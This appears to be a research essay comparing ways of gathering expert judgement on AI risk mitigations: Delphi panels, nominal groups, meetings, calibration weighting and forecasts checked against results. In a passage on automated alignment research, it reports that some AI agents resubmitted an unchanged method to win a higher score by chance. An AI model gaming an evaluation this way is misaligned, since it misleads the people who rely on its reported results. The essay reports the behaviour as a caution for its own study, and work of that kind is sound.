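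These experiments measure three different things. **Convergence** is how close the members of one panel end up to each other. **Reliability** is whether another panel of similar people, using the same procedure, would reach the same result. **Accuracy** is whether the result is right. If nine experts meet and all rate third-party audits 4 out of 5, they have converged completely. If nine similar experts follow the same procedure the next day and all rate audits 2, the procedure is unreliable, even though each panel reached full consensus. Even if both panels had rated audits 4, that rating could still be wrong.

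### Producing ideas

In 1974, Andrew Van de Ven and Andre Delbecq, two of the inventors of the nominal group technique, compared it with the Delphi method and with ordinary open discussion. *The effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting group decision making processes* (2014), a blog post about the experiment, reports that they divided 420 people into 60 groups of seven, with 20 groups for each method, and asked them to define the job of a part-time counsellor in a student dormitory. They counted each group's unique ideas and asked participants how satisfied they were.

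The nominal groups and the Delphi groups produced similar numbers of ideas, and both produced significantly more than the open discussions. Participants were more satisfied with the nominal groups than with the other two formats. In exit interviews, Delphi participants complained about the lack of contact with other group members.

This result would be more convincing from someone who hadn't invented one of the methods. But the task is fairly similar to the start of an exercise on AI risk mitigations, since both ask for a list and have no correct answer.

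Brainstorming researchers have long studied why open discussion does badly, using a simpler comparison. They ask some people to think of ideas together and others to do so alone, then pool the ideas of those who worked alone, counting duplicates once. (Psychologists also call these pooled individuals a "nominal group", although they never meet or vote.) *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Pooled individuals produced more ideas in 18 of them. There was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of two.

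Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to test three explanations. One is free riding, where people make less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what. They asked 48 German schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, and told some of them that the researchers would compare each person's output. Groups of four averaged 32 ideas when they expected individual comparisons and 24 when they expected only a group total. But four people working alone produced a pooled 84 and 65 ideas under the same instructions, so most of the gap remained.

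Fear of what others will think can reduce the number of ideas people produce, but it didn't explain the gap between groups and individuals either. Psychology students who worked alone on how to increase economic growth produced 46 ideas on average when they had no audience, 29 when they believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, and 24 when they believed that other students would watch a recording in class. An organiser who invites a regulator to observe should probably worry about this drop. In the next experiment, however, individuals who expected judges and an audience still produced at least 66 ideas when their ideas were pooled, while the best group condition averaged 53.

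The remaining explanation was **production blocking**, which means that only one person can talk at a time, so everyone else has to wait. To test this, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and lights that showed when somebody else was speaking. Some had to wait until the lights were off before speaking, as they would in a conversation, and others could ignore the lights. The topic was how to reduce unemployment in Germany.

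| Condition | Average number of ideas from four people |
| --- | --- |
| Together around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for their turn, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for their turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Alone, without lights | 106 |

With only three groups in each condition, the differences among the first three rows may be chance, but the gap between those rows and the last two is too large to be. Waiting roughly halved the number of ideas, even when people couldn't hear what the others were saying. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the groups that met, so lack of time wasn't the problem. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so while they wait to say one, they may not think of the next.

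The effect of waiting to speak should carry over to AI mitigations, because it doesn't depend on the topic. It supports the silent writing at the start of a nominal group, and equally supports asking experts for ideas by email without a meeting. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl found that the most successful remedies for blocking only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone.

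There are two reasons not to make too much of this result. The students in each experiment knew roughly the same things, whereas in a workshop a lawyer's remark about liability might give a security engineer an idea she would not have had alone. AI exercises also rarely lack ideas, since a single database already holds 831, so the quality of ideas matters more than the number. In the schoolboys' experiment, raters who scored originality and feasibility found between six and 13 good ideas for each set of individuals whose ideas were pooled, and two or three for each group. The individuals' ideas were no better on average, and they had more good ones because they had more ideas overall.

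### Knowledge that only one person has

The best argument for a meeting is that experts can share what they know with each other, but in practice they often don't.

Suppose five experts have to choose between third-party audits and incident reporting. All five know the same two arguments for audits, and each also knows one argument against audits that the others don't: there are too few auditors, companies will pick lenient ones, trade secrets will limit access, models may behave differently during tests, and the law won't cover foreign developers. Each expert prefers audits because they know two arguments for them and only one against, although the group as a whole knows five against. If they mostly discuss the two arguments they all know, they will choose audits unanimously and with more confidence than before.

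In a classic 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of several candidates for student body president. When every student had read everything about the candidates, most groups chose the one with the best record. When the researchers divided the same information among the members, so that some of the best candidate's strengths were known to only one person each, most groups chose somebody else. Psychologists call this arrangement a **hidden profile**. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information, and they talked much more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew.

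This seems to be the laboratory finding most relevant to AI mitigations. Organisers recruit people from different fields, so many useful facts are known to only one or two members of the panel. Real experts have an advantage over the students, because they know who the lawyer is and can ask her about law. Their disadvantage is that nobody on a panel about audits knows how many arguments are still missing, or whether they would change the decision. The experimenters designed their puzzle so that the full information pointed to one best candidate, and a group that found all of it could often see that.

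A written survey is not necessarily safer than a workshop. In the example, a one-round survey would also give a unanimous vote for audits, because each expert would vote using only what she herself knew. A Delphi study at least makes everyone write something before hearing from the others, but whether that brings out the hidden arguments depends on the question. If the form asks experts to justify their ratings, all five may write down the same two arguments for audits, since those are their reasons for favouring them. It would be better to ask each expert for the strongest argument *against* her own rating, and for anything she knows that others on the panel probably don't. A workshop organiser can ask for the same things beforehand and read out the answers.

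Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups communicating by computer did no better on hidden profiles than groups that met in person. Live typed discussion differs from a Delphi round, though, and it would be useful to know how Delphi panels perform on the same tasks.

### Rating the same list by post and in person

Medicine provides the closest parallel to rating AI mitigations. Panels of doctors regularly rate long lists of treatments, often based on patchy evidence, and researchers have occasionally had several panels rate the same list.

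In 2003, Donna Washington and colleagues reported one such comparison, about surgery to restore blood flow to the heart and about hysterectomy. For each operation, three panels followed the RAND/UCLA method with its usual meeting, and one panel did everything by mail. The researchers measured agreement with **kappa**, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of judgments agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa between the mail panel and the meeting panels was 0.57 for which heart operations were inappropriate, 0.70 for which hysterectomies were inappropriate, and 0.76 for which heart operations were necessary. The meeting panels matched each other about as well, so replacing a meeting with a mail panel changed the result about as much as replacing it with another meeting would have.

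*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2006) compared four nominal groups with four Delphi panels, measuring convergence, reliability and fit with the evidence separately. In England, 213 general practitioners and mental health professionals rated the appropriateness of four treatments, including antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, for three conditions, including chronic back pain. Everyone first rated the treatments by post and later rated them again after feedback, but only the nominal groups met to discuss them.

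| What the study measured | Nominal groups | Delphi panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convergence: how close were the members of a panel to each other? | Closer, in both rounds | Further apart |
| Reliability: how well did similar panels match? (kappa) | 0.41 and 0.65 | 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Fit with the research evidence | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The panels that met showed more agreement within each panel than the written panels did, but less agreement between panels. Judging the two methods by consensus within each panel would therefore have favored meetings, the less reliable method.

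Both differences need careful interpretation. The members of the nominal groups already gave more similar answers in the first round, when they had only filled in a questionnaire at home, so the meeting can't have caused that similarity. Perhaps people who are willing to travel to a meeting are more alike than people who will only return a form.

Much of the gap in reliability may come from panel size. The comparison was part of a larger research programme that aimed for 11 people in each meeting and put 46 in each mail panel, of whom about 42 finished (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007, *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*). The median rating of a large panel depends less on who happens to be in it. By a rough calculation from the spread of ratings in that paper, chance alone would often make the medians of two panels of 11 differ by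 about a point on the study's nine-point scale, and those of two panels of 42 by about half a point. The meetings themselves may explain some of the rest, since a persuasive member can move one group and not another. *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) reported that even slight negativity can significantly influence a nominal group's final vote.

If postal surveys are more reliable because they allow larger panels, that may be reason enough to choose them. A questionnaire can go to 42 people as easily as to 11, but 42 people can't easily hold a discussion. However, the result gives no reason to expect a Delphi panel of 11 to be more reliable than a meeting of 11, and many AI studies have panels closer to 11 than to 42.

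The study's closest measure of accuracy was its comparison of the ratings with the evidence. The odds ratio was 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.61), where 1 would mean no difference, so either method could have a moderate advantage. Most AI mitigations have no trials to compare the ratings with.

### Feedback, discussion and profession

Carpenter and colleagues also studied why individual clinicians changed their ratings. They had data on 346 people in 20 panels, of which 16 met and four worked by mail. Everyone rated 64 clinical scenarios twice on a scale from 1 to 9.

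The best predictor of a change was how far a person had been from the rest of the panel. For each point a person's first rating was above the median, their second rating tended to fall by about 0.3 points, and people below the median tended to rise by a similar amount. People with more extreme opinions moved proportionately less. Some of this movement would happen without feedback, because an unusually high rating is often partly a slip or a passing mood, and the same person will tend to give a more ordinary one next time. The study had no group that rated twice without feedback, so it can't separate this effect from persuasion or conformity.

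Holding a meeting made surprisingly little difference to the average. Ratings became more favourable to treatment between the rounds, and this shift was only 0.15 points smaller in the mail panels. (As in the made-up audit panel, individual changes may have cancelled out.)

Profession affected ratings far more than whether panels met or worked by mail. For chronic fatigue syndrome, general practitioners' first ratings of cognitive behavioural therapy were about 1.2 points lower than those of mental health professionals, after adjusting for other factors. This gap was eight times the difference between meeting and mail. The two professions also reacted differently to feedback. Mental health professionals became less favourable towards brief psychodynamic therapy, while general practitioners' views did not change.

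Other studies of medical panels had similar findings. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared different kinds of people within panels and 30 that compared whole panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. People are more critical of criteria that apply to their own performance. The review found no clear pattern by country, and specialty was the only characteristic with much general evidence.

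AI auditors will probably rate audits highly, and companies will probably be harsher on rules they would have to follow, as lab staff seemed to be in the 2023 survey. An organiser who spends weeks choosing between a workshop and a Delphi study should probably spend more than an afternoon choosing whom to invite. Hutchings and Raine recommend panels that mix specialties, because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions.

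These medical results should carry over better than the brainstorming ones, since the participants were professionals with different training who rated a list of interventions on a numerical scale. But the clinicians who answered by mail had a systematic review of the research and detailed descriptions of each treatment. Experts on AI mitigations often get neither, so they are more likely to disagree about what an item means, which makes discussion more useful for them than it was for the clinicians. The clinicians were also drawn from a random sample of practitioners rather than chosen for special expertise, and only 7% to 9% of that sample agreed to take part.

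### Accuracy on questions with known answers

To measure accuracy directly, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, used ten almanac questions with known answers. For example, students had to estimate the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. The 227 students worked in 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each method. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose payout depended on the right answer, and the final price served as the group's estimate.

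| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Delphi | 5.6 |
| Nominal group | 5.9 |
| Prediction market | 7.1 |
| Open meeting | 7.2 |

The order is roughly what the researchers expected, but the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. On individual questions, Delphi beat open meetings twice and never lost, while prediction markets lost three times and never won. The researchers also compared each method with the plain average of the estimates people made before any contact with their group, which takes much less effort to obtain. Over all ten questions, only Delphi was significantly better than this average.

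An older experiment had less favorable results for both structured methods. In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978), 324 students made three estimates for each of four problems, such as the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills that weigh a pound. Between estimates, some discussed their reasons in a nominal group, some read each other's reasons in a Delphi group, and some thought about the problem again on their own. The nominal groups had significantly larger errors than the other two conditions. Averages of people who had worked alone were at least as accurate as the Delphi groups. Groups of 11 were no more accurate than groups of three.

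Participants in all three conditions grew more confident with each estimate, including those who had heard nothing new. The Delphi and nominal groups seem to have become slightly less accurate as their confidence rose. Participants liked the nominal groups best, although these gave the worst answers. Boje and Murnighan noticed that some students tried to influence the others by mentioning relevant expertise, such as an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank.

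Delphi does somewhat better in the wider literature. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups beat ordinary interacting groups, one in which they did worse and two ties. Graefe and Armstrong dropped two of the papers because they didn't measure accuracy on numerical questions, which leaves three wins, one loss and two ties. Rowe and Wright also counted 12 wins for Delphi, two losses and two ties against plain averages of separate estimates. They found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured methods, including nominal groups. These counts don't account for the size of each study or of the difference it found, so they support little more than the conclusion that Delphi is somewhat better than open discussion.

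Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from real ones, for instance in the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they get. Students guessing facts about Jupiter have little to learn from each other's guesses. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody would have special knowledge. They expect structured methods to have a larger advantage when people know different things or when their boss is present, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test this.

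The accuracy results are the weakest guide to AI mitigations. Averaging works in a quiz because some people guess too high and others too low, so many of the errors cancel out. But if a whole panel overrates audits because everyone has read the same three optimistic reports, neither averaging nor a second round will remove the error.

The findings about satisfaction are probably safer to apply. In the experiment by Graefe and Armstrong, participants rated nominal groups highest on almost every measure, from cooperation to whether the time was well spent. If the panel members will also have to carry out the shortlisted mitigations, their goodwill has some practical value, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the shortlist is right.

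### How to run the missing experiment

A direct comparison of meetings and written panels on AI mitigations wouldn't be especially hard. An organiser who recruited 120 experts could sort them by profession, then randomly assign them to 12 panels of ten with a similar mix of professions. Four panels would hold a workshop, four would do a Delphi study by email, and four would just answer the questionnaire twice. All the panels would get the same list, definitions and evidence summary, and each expert would rate the mitigations privately at the start and at the end.

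The organiser can measure reliability because each method has several panels. Four panels form six pairs, and the organiser can count how many mitigations each pair of shortlists has in common. Equal panel sizes avoid the problem in the study by Hutchings and colleagues. The panels that only answer twice show how much ratings drift without feedback, a comparison missing from the work of Carpenter and colleagues.

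Nobody could score the final shortlists for accuracy, but the organiser could test how well each method spreads knowledge with a version of the hidden-profile experiment that doesn't need a correct answer. She could give each expert a short briefing containing one true, relevant fact that nobody else on the panel receives, such as how long a recent audit took, and then count how many of the ten facts appear in the panel's notes or comments.

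Something similar has worked in health research. *Conducting Online Expert Panels* (Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues, 2011) put 119 people in four parallel online panels of different sizes, with three week-long phases, to test whether the findings would replicate. A large Delphi study of AI could run the same kind of test at almost no extra cost by randomly splitting its panel in half and keeping the halves apart until the end.

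## Do expert ratings predict what mitigations achieve?

Experts can agree about a mitigation and still be wrong about it. Nearly all the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported third-party audits, but their answers don't show how many dangerous models an audit would catch.

A larger panel doesn't remove an error that the experts share. Suppose a mitigation would cut a risk by 10%, but experts' estimates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 experts, the standard error of the average is 20/√100 = 2 points, so the organiser would report a reduction of 40%, give or take 4 points. That estimate would still be 30 points too high. Measuring the shared error in practice requires having people predict an intervention's results and then testing it.

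### Predictions that researchers later checked

Behavioural scientists have compared expert forecasts with experimental results several times. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had people press two keys alternately for ten minutes under various incentives. Academic economists saw the results for three incentives and predicted the other 15. Their average forecast was close to the real results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank and field did not predict who was accurate. The economists were more accurate than non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the incentives, which is the skill a shortlist depends on.

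Bowen (2022) reanalysed this study and four others, with 640 forecasters in total, in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. In the key-pressing study, a straight line through the three known results predicted at least as well as the economists. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Bowen scored individual predictions, which are noisier than their average. But the economists also shared a bias, expecting a two-week delay in payment to reduce key-presses by 71 out of about 2,000, when it reduced them by 25.

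The best-known of the five is a trial with 61,293 members of an American gym chain, reported in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021). It compared 54 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards. About 45% of them significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges, including professors and practitioners of behavioural science, failed to predict which programmes would work best.

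The table shows forecasts from three of Bowen's five studies, along with a later one about AI.

| What people predicted | Forecasters | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra weekly gym visits from an average programme | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from an average text message | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Effect of an average "nudge" in trials by two American nudge units, in percentage points | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 | 1.6 |
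| Share of novices with AI help who finish three laboratory tasks | 77 forecasters and experts | 27% | 5.2% |

Some of these figures are uncertain because sources disagree. The gym prediction is about 15 times the result, but Shaywitz (2022), in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*, quotes the gym study as finding its judges "9.1 times too optimistic". One possible explanation is that the practitioners predicted total visits, not extra ones. The comparison group averaged 1.48 visits a week, so a prediction of 2.5 total visits would mean an increase of about one, which is still six times too high. For the flu messages, Bowen found that scientists overestimated the effect, but Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, reports that they underestimated it by about 25%.

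Collins also doubts that the gym study shows experts can't rank interventions. Each judge saw only three programmes, and practitioners made only five predictions per programme. The trial could not reliably distinguish most of the programmes, so even a perfect forecaster might have appeared to fail. In the flu study, where people judged all 22 messages, lay people's predictions correlated with the results at 0.6, while predictions by the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with them. An organiser should therefore let each expert see the whole list, or a large part of it, before estimating effects.

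Experience running trials may make forecasts slightly more accurate. In the nudge-unit trials, the forecasters who had run the most trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points and those who had run none overestimated them by 3.6, but this difference could be due to chance.

The last row of the table is the closest to AI policy, although it concerns a danger and not a mitigation. In a randomised trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to building a virus, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts before the results were known. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists knew the most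 about laboratory work but had no visible advantage in predicting how novices would do. Their median forecasts, 30% and 40%, were the furthest off. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) were closest, with 8% and 16%. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and there were only 17 virologists.

Behavioural scientists have hundreds of past trials to learn from, while experts on AI mitigations have very few, so the AI experts are probably no better calibrated. But gym reminders are very different from audits of AI models, so dividing an AI panel's estimates by nine would not be a sound correction.

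### Asking for a pair of probabilities

This kind of error can go unnoticed in ratings indefinitely, because no result could show that a 4 out of 5 was too high. A checkable question names a harm, a date and a mitigation, and asks how probable the harm is with and without the mitigation. The Delphi study of AI risks asked for both probabilities but didn't specify the "pragmatic mitigations", so experts had to imagine them.

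In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.25% assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

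The experts then added two safeguards to that scenario. AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%.

An organiser can express this effect in several ways.

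| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute reduction | 1.25% - 0.4% | 0.85 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 0.85 / 1.25 | 68% |
| Share of the AI-related increase removed | 0.85 / (1.25 - 0.3) | 89% |
| Expected deaths avoided in the year, at least | 0.0085 × 100,000 | 850 |

The absolute reduction in risk is the most useful figure for funders because they can weigh it against the cost and compare it across risks. A mitigation that removes 90% of a tiny risk may be worth less than one that removes 10% of a large risk.

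These calculations use the whole panel's medians, which can be misleading. The three made-up experts below have the same medians as the real panel.

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| B | 1.25% | 1% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 0.3% | 94% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

The medians of the two middle columns give a reduction of 68%, but two of the three experts expect only 20%. Calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median is safer.

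The headline estimate also covers both safeguards together. To decide whether to shortlist just one, an organiser needs each expert's probability with neither safeguard, with each alone, and with both. The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects, because someone stopped by a jailbreak defence never places an order that a DNA company could refuse.

The wording of a question can also change experts' estimates. Experts asked "What is the risk if governments require screening?" may think about why governments would do that. A frightening near miss might have prompted the requirement, in which case the risk might be higher in the world with screening. Wording such as "Suppose that a law took effect tomorrow, with everything else unchanged" comes closer to isolating the law's effect.

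Even a well-worded pair of forecasts can be only partly checked. By the end of 2028 the safeguards will be in place or they won't, so nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise. And if no epidemic happens, as all these forecasts make likely, the result will hardly distinguish an expert who said 0.4% from one who said 1.25%. It therefore makes sense to also ask about outcomes that are more common and come sooner, such as what share of 100 disguised test orders DNA companies will fill next year, with and without the law.

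The same study contained some questions like this, about when AI would reach certain capabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. One panel therefore underestimated AI on a written test, while another overestimated it in the laboratory. Adjusting both forecasts on the assumption that experts generally overestimate AI, or that they generally underestimate it, would have made one of them worse.

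### Giving more weight to accurate experts

An expert is well **calibrated** if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. An organiser can measure this by asking **calibration questions**, which are questions the experts don't know the answers to but the organiser does, or soon will. Unpublished test results are a good source of these questions. For example, the organiser could ask, "In what share of attempts did outside testers get past this company's new filter?"

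Roger Cooke, a mathematician, built a method of **performance weighting** on such questions. For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Experts are well calibrated if the range from low to high contains the truth about nine times out of ten, so an expert whose ranges contain only four of ten answers is overconfident. Someone who always answered "between 0% and 100%" would capture every answer but provide no information, so Cooke also scores how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

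Suppose three experts expect a mitigation to cut a risk by 20%, 40% and 60%. Their plain average is 40%. If their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 28%. (Cooke's method combines the experts' whole ranges, but the principle is the same.)

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies. They used some of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combined answers. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies. Cooke had invented the method, and the nominal group technique was likewise tested by someone who had invented it.

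Parry and colleagues scored their 77 forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes and looked separately at the best 15, ten of whom were superforecasters and none virologists. This group's median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. The full range of opinion was far wider than the gap between these medians, so in this case the choice of weights mattered less than one might expect.

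The main difficulty is finding calibration questions that resemble the question the panel is asked. Skill at predicting how a filter performs may not carry over to predicting what a whistleblower law would do. A panel that covers both subjects probably needs separate calibration questions and weights for each.

### The IDEA protocol and a test of discussion

The **IDEA protocol** ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate") collects numerical estimates in a sequence much like that of the RAND/UCLA method. Experts first look into the question on their own and privately give their lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences and privately estimate again. The organiser averages the second set of estimates, with or without performance weights. Because the estimates are numerical, the organiser can also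 score them later.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used a similar protocol, though with ratings, to study AI safety research. Ten safety researchers judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored it again. The team then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

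| Judgments compared | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with "strong" confidence | 59% | 68% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Discussion alone did not improve on that, and the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues raised agreement further by keeping only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that a single other researcher had scored in full. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most other models did about as well as chance.

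The 77% figure covers only cases that the team selected because the answer seemed clear. On an ordinary pair of proposals, two experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Nobody carried out the projects, so even full agreement would not show that the preferred ones would have succeeded.

In the recorded discussions, about a third of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. Panel designers could prevent many of these by writing clearer items and providing a summary of the evidence. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and experiments can settle some of these. A further 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

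### Mitigations that researchers have tested

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran such experiments on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Each mitigation was a way of training the model further. Most came from AI agents, which proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

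The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score after training - score before) / (perfect score - score before)

If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed (80 - 60) / (100 - 60) = 50% of the gap to full resistance. The team used three to five tests for each behaviour and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

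For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All had published on at least one of the behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas for seven behaviours, and the team implemented and tested each idea. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero.

That result is discouraging for expert judgement, though the scoring was strict. A method that helped on two tests and did nothing on a third scored zero. The researchers also could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, and giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Asking a panel which training method sounds most promising is a poor use of the panel when a trial takes half an hour and an agent costs about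 $4 an hour.

Measured effectiveness can also differ from real effectiveness. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned to a single test did not work more generally. The methods they report also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the team did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some agents also resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which a human team under pressure to show results could also do.

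### What still needs judgement

*Automated Researchers* deals with failures that people already know how to measure. When they don't know how, research can look convincing but contain serious mistakes that nobody notices, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls "undetected systematic errors". Many mitigations have one part that an organiser can test and another that experts have to judge.

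| Mitigation | What a test could measure | What experts still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output filtering | How many attacks get through, with and without the filter | Whether determined attackers will find new methods |
| Screening of DNA orders | How many disguised test orders companies fill | Whether attackers can get DNA another way |
| Third-party audits | How many deliberately planted flaws auditors find | Whether companies will act on what auditors report |
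| Incident reporting | How many known incidents companies report | Whether regulators will learn enough to prevent a larger one |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether staff know how to report and say they would | Whether a report would stop a disaster in time |

Anyone who runs such a test should plan for a smaller effect than the experts expect. *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study of forecasts about pandemic messages, points out that overestimating an effect leads researchers to run trials too small to detect it.

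Whistleblower protection is hard to test because few companies build the most capable models, serious disclosures are rare, and a national law covers everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Experts can still make their judgement easier to examine by splitting it into steps. The made-up estimates below are for the chance that an employee stops a company that is about to release a dangerous model.

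| Step | Without protection | With protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee notices the danger | 50% | 50% |
| She reports it, if she notices | 20% | 50% |
| Someone acts in time, if she reports it | 40% | 40% |
| All three happen | 4% | 10% |

The release goes ahead in 96% of cases without protection and 90% with it, so the law cuts this risk by 6/96, or about 6%. An expert who had "strongly agreed" that whistleblower protection is effective might be surprised that her own answer is so low. She might also notice that giving a regulator the staff to follow up reports would double the law's effect, by raising the last step from 40% to 80%.

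An anonymous survey of employees could check the second step, at least roughly, and records from aviation or finance could inform the third. The first step depends on how easily the people who work on the model can see the danger, and asking them may be the best available way to find out.
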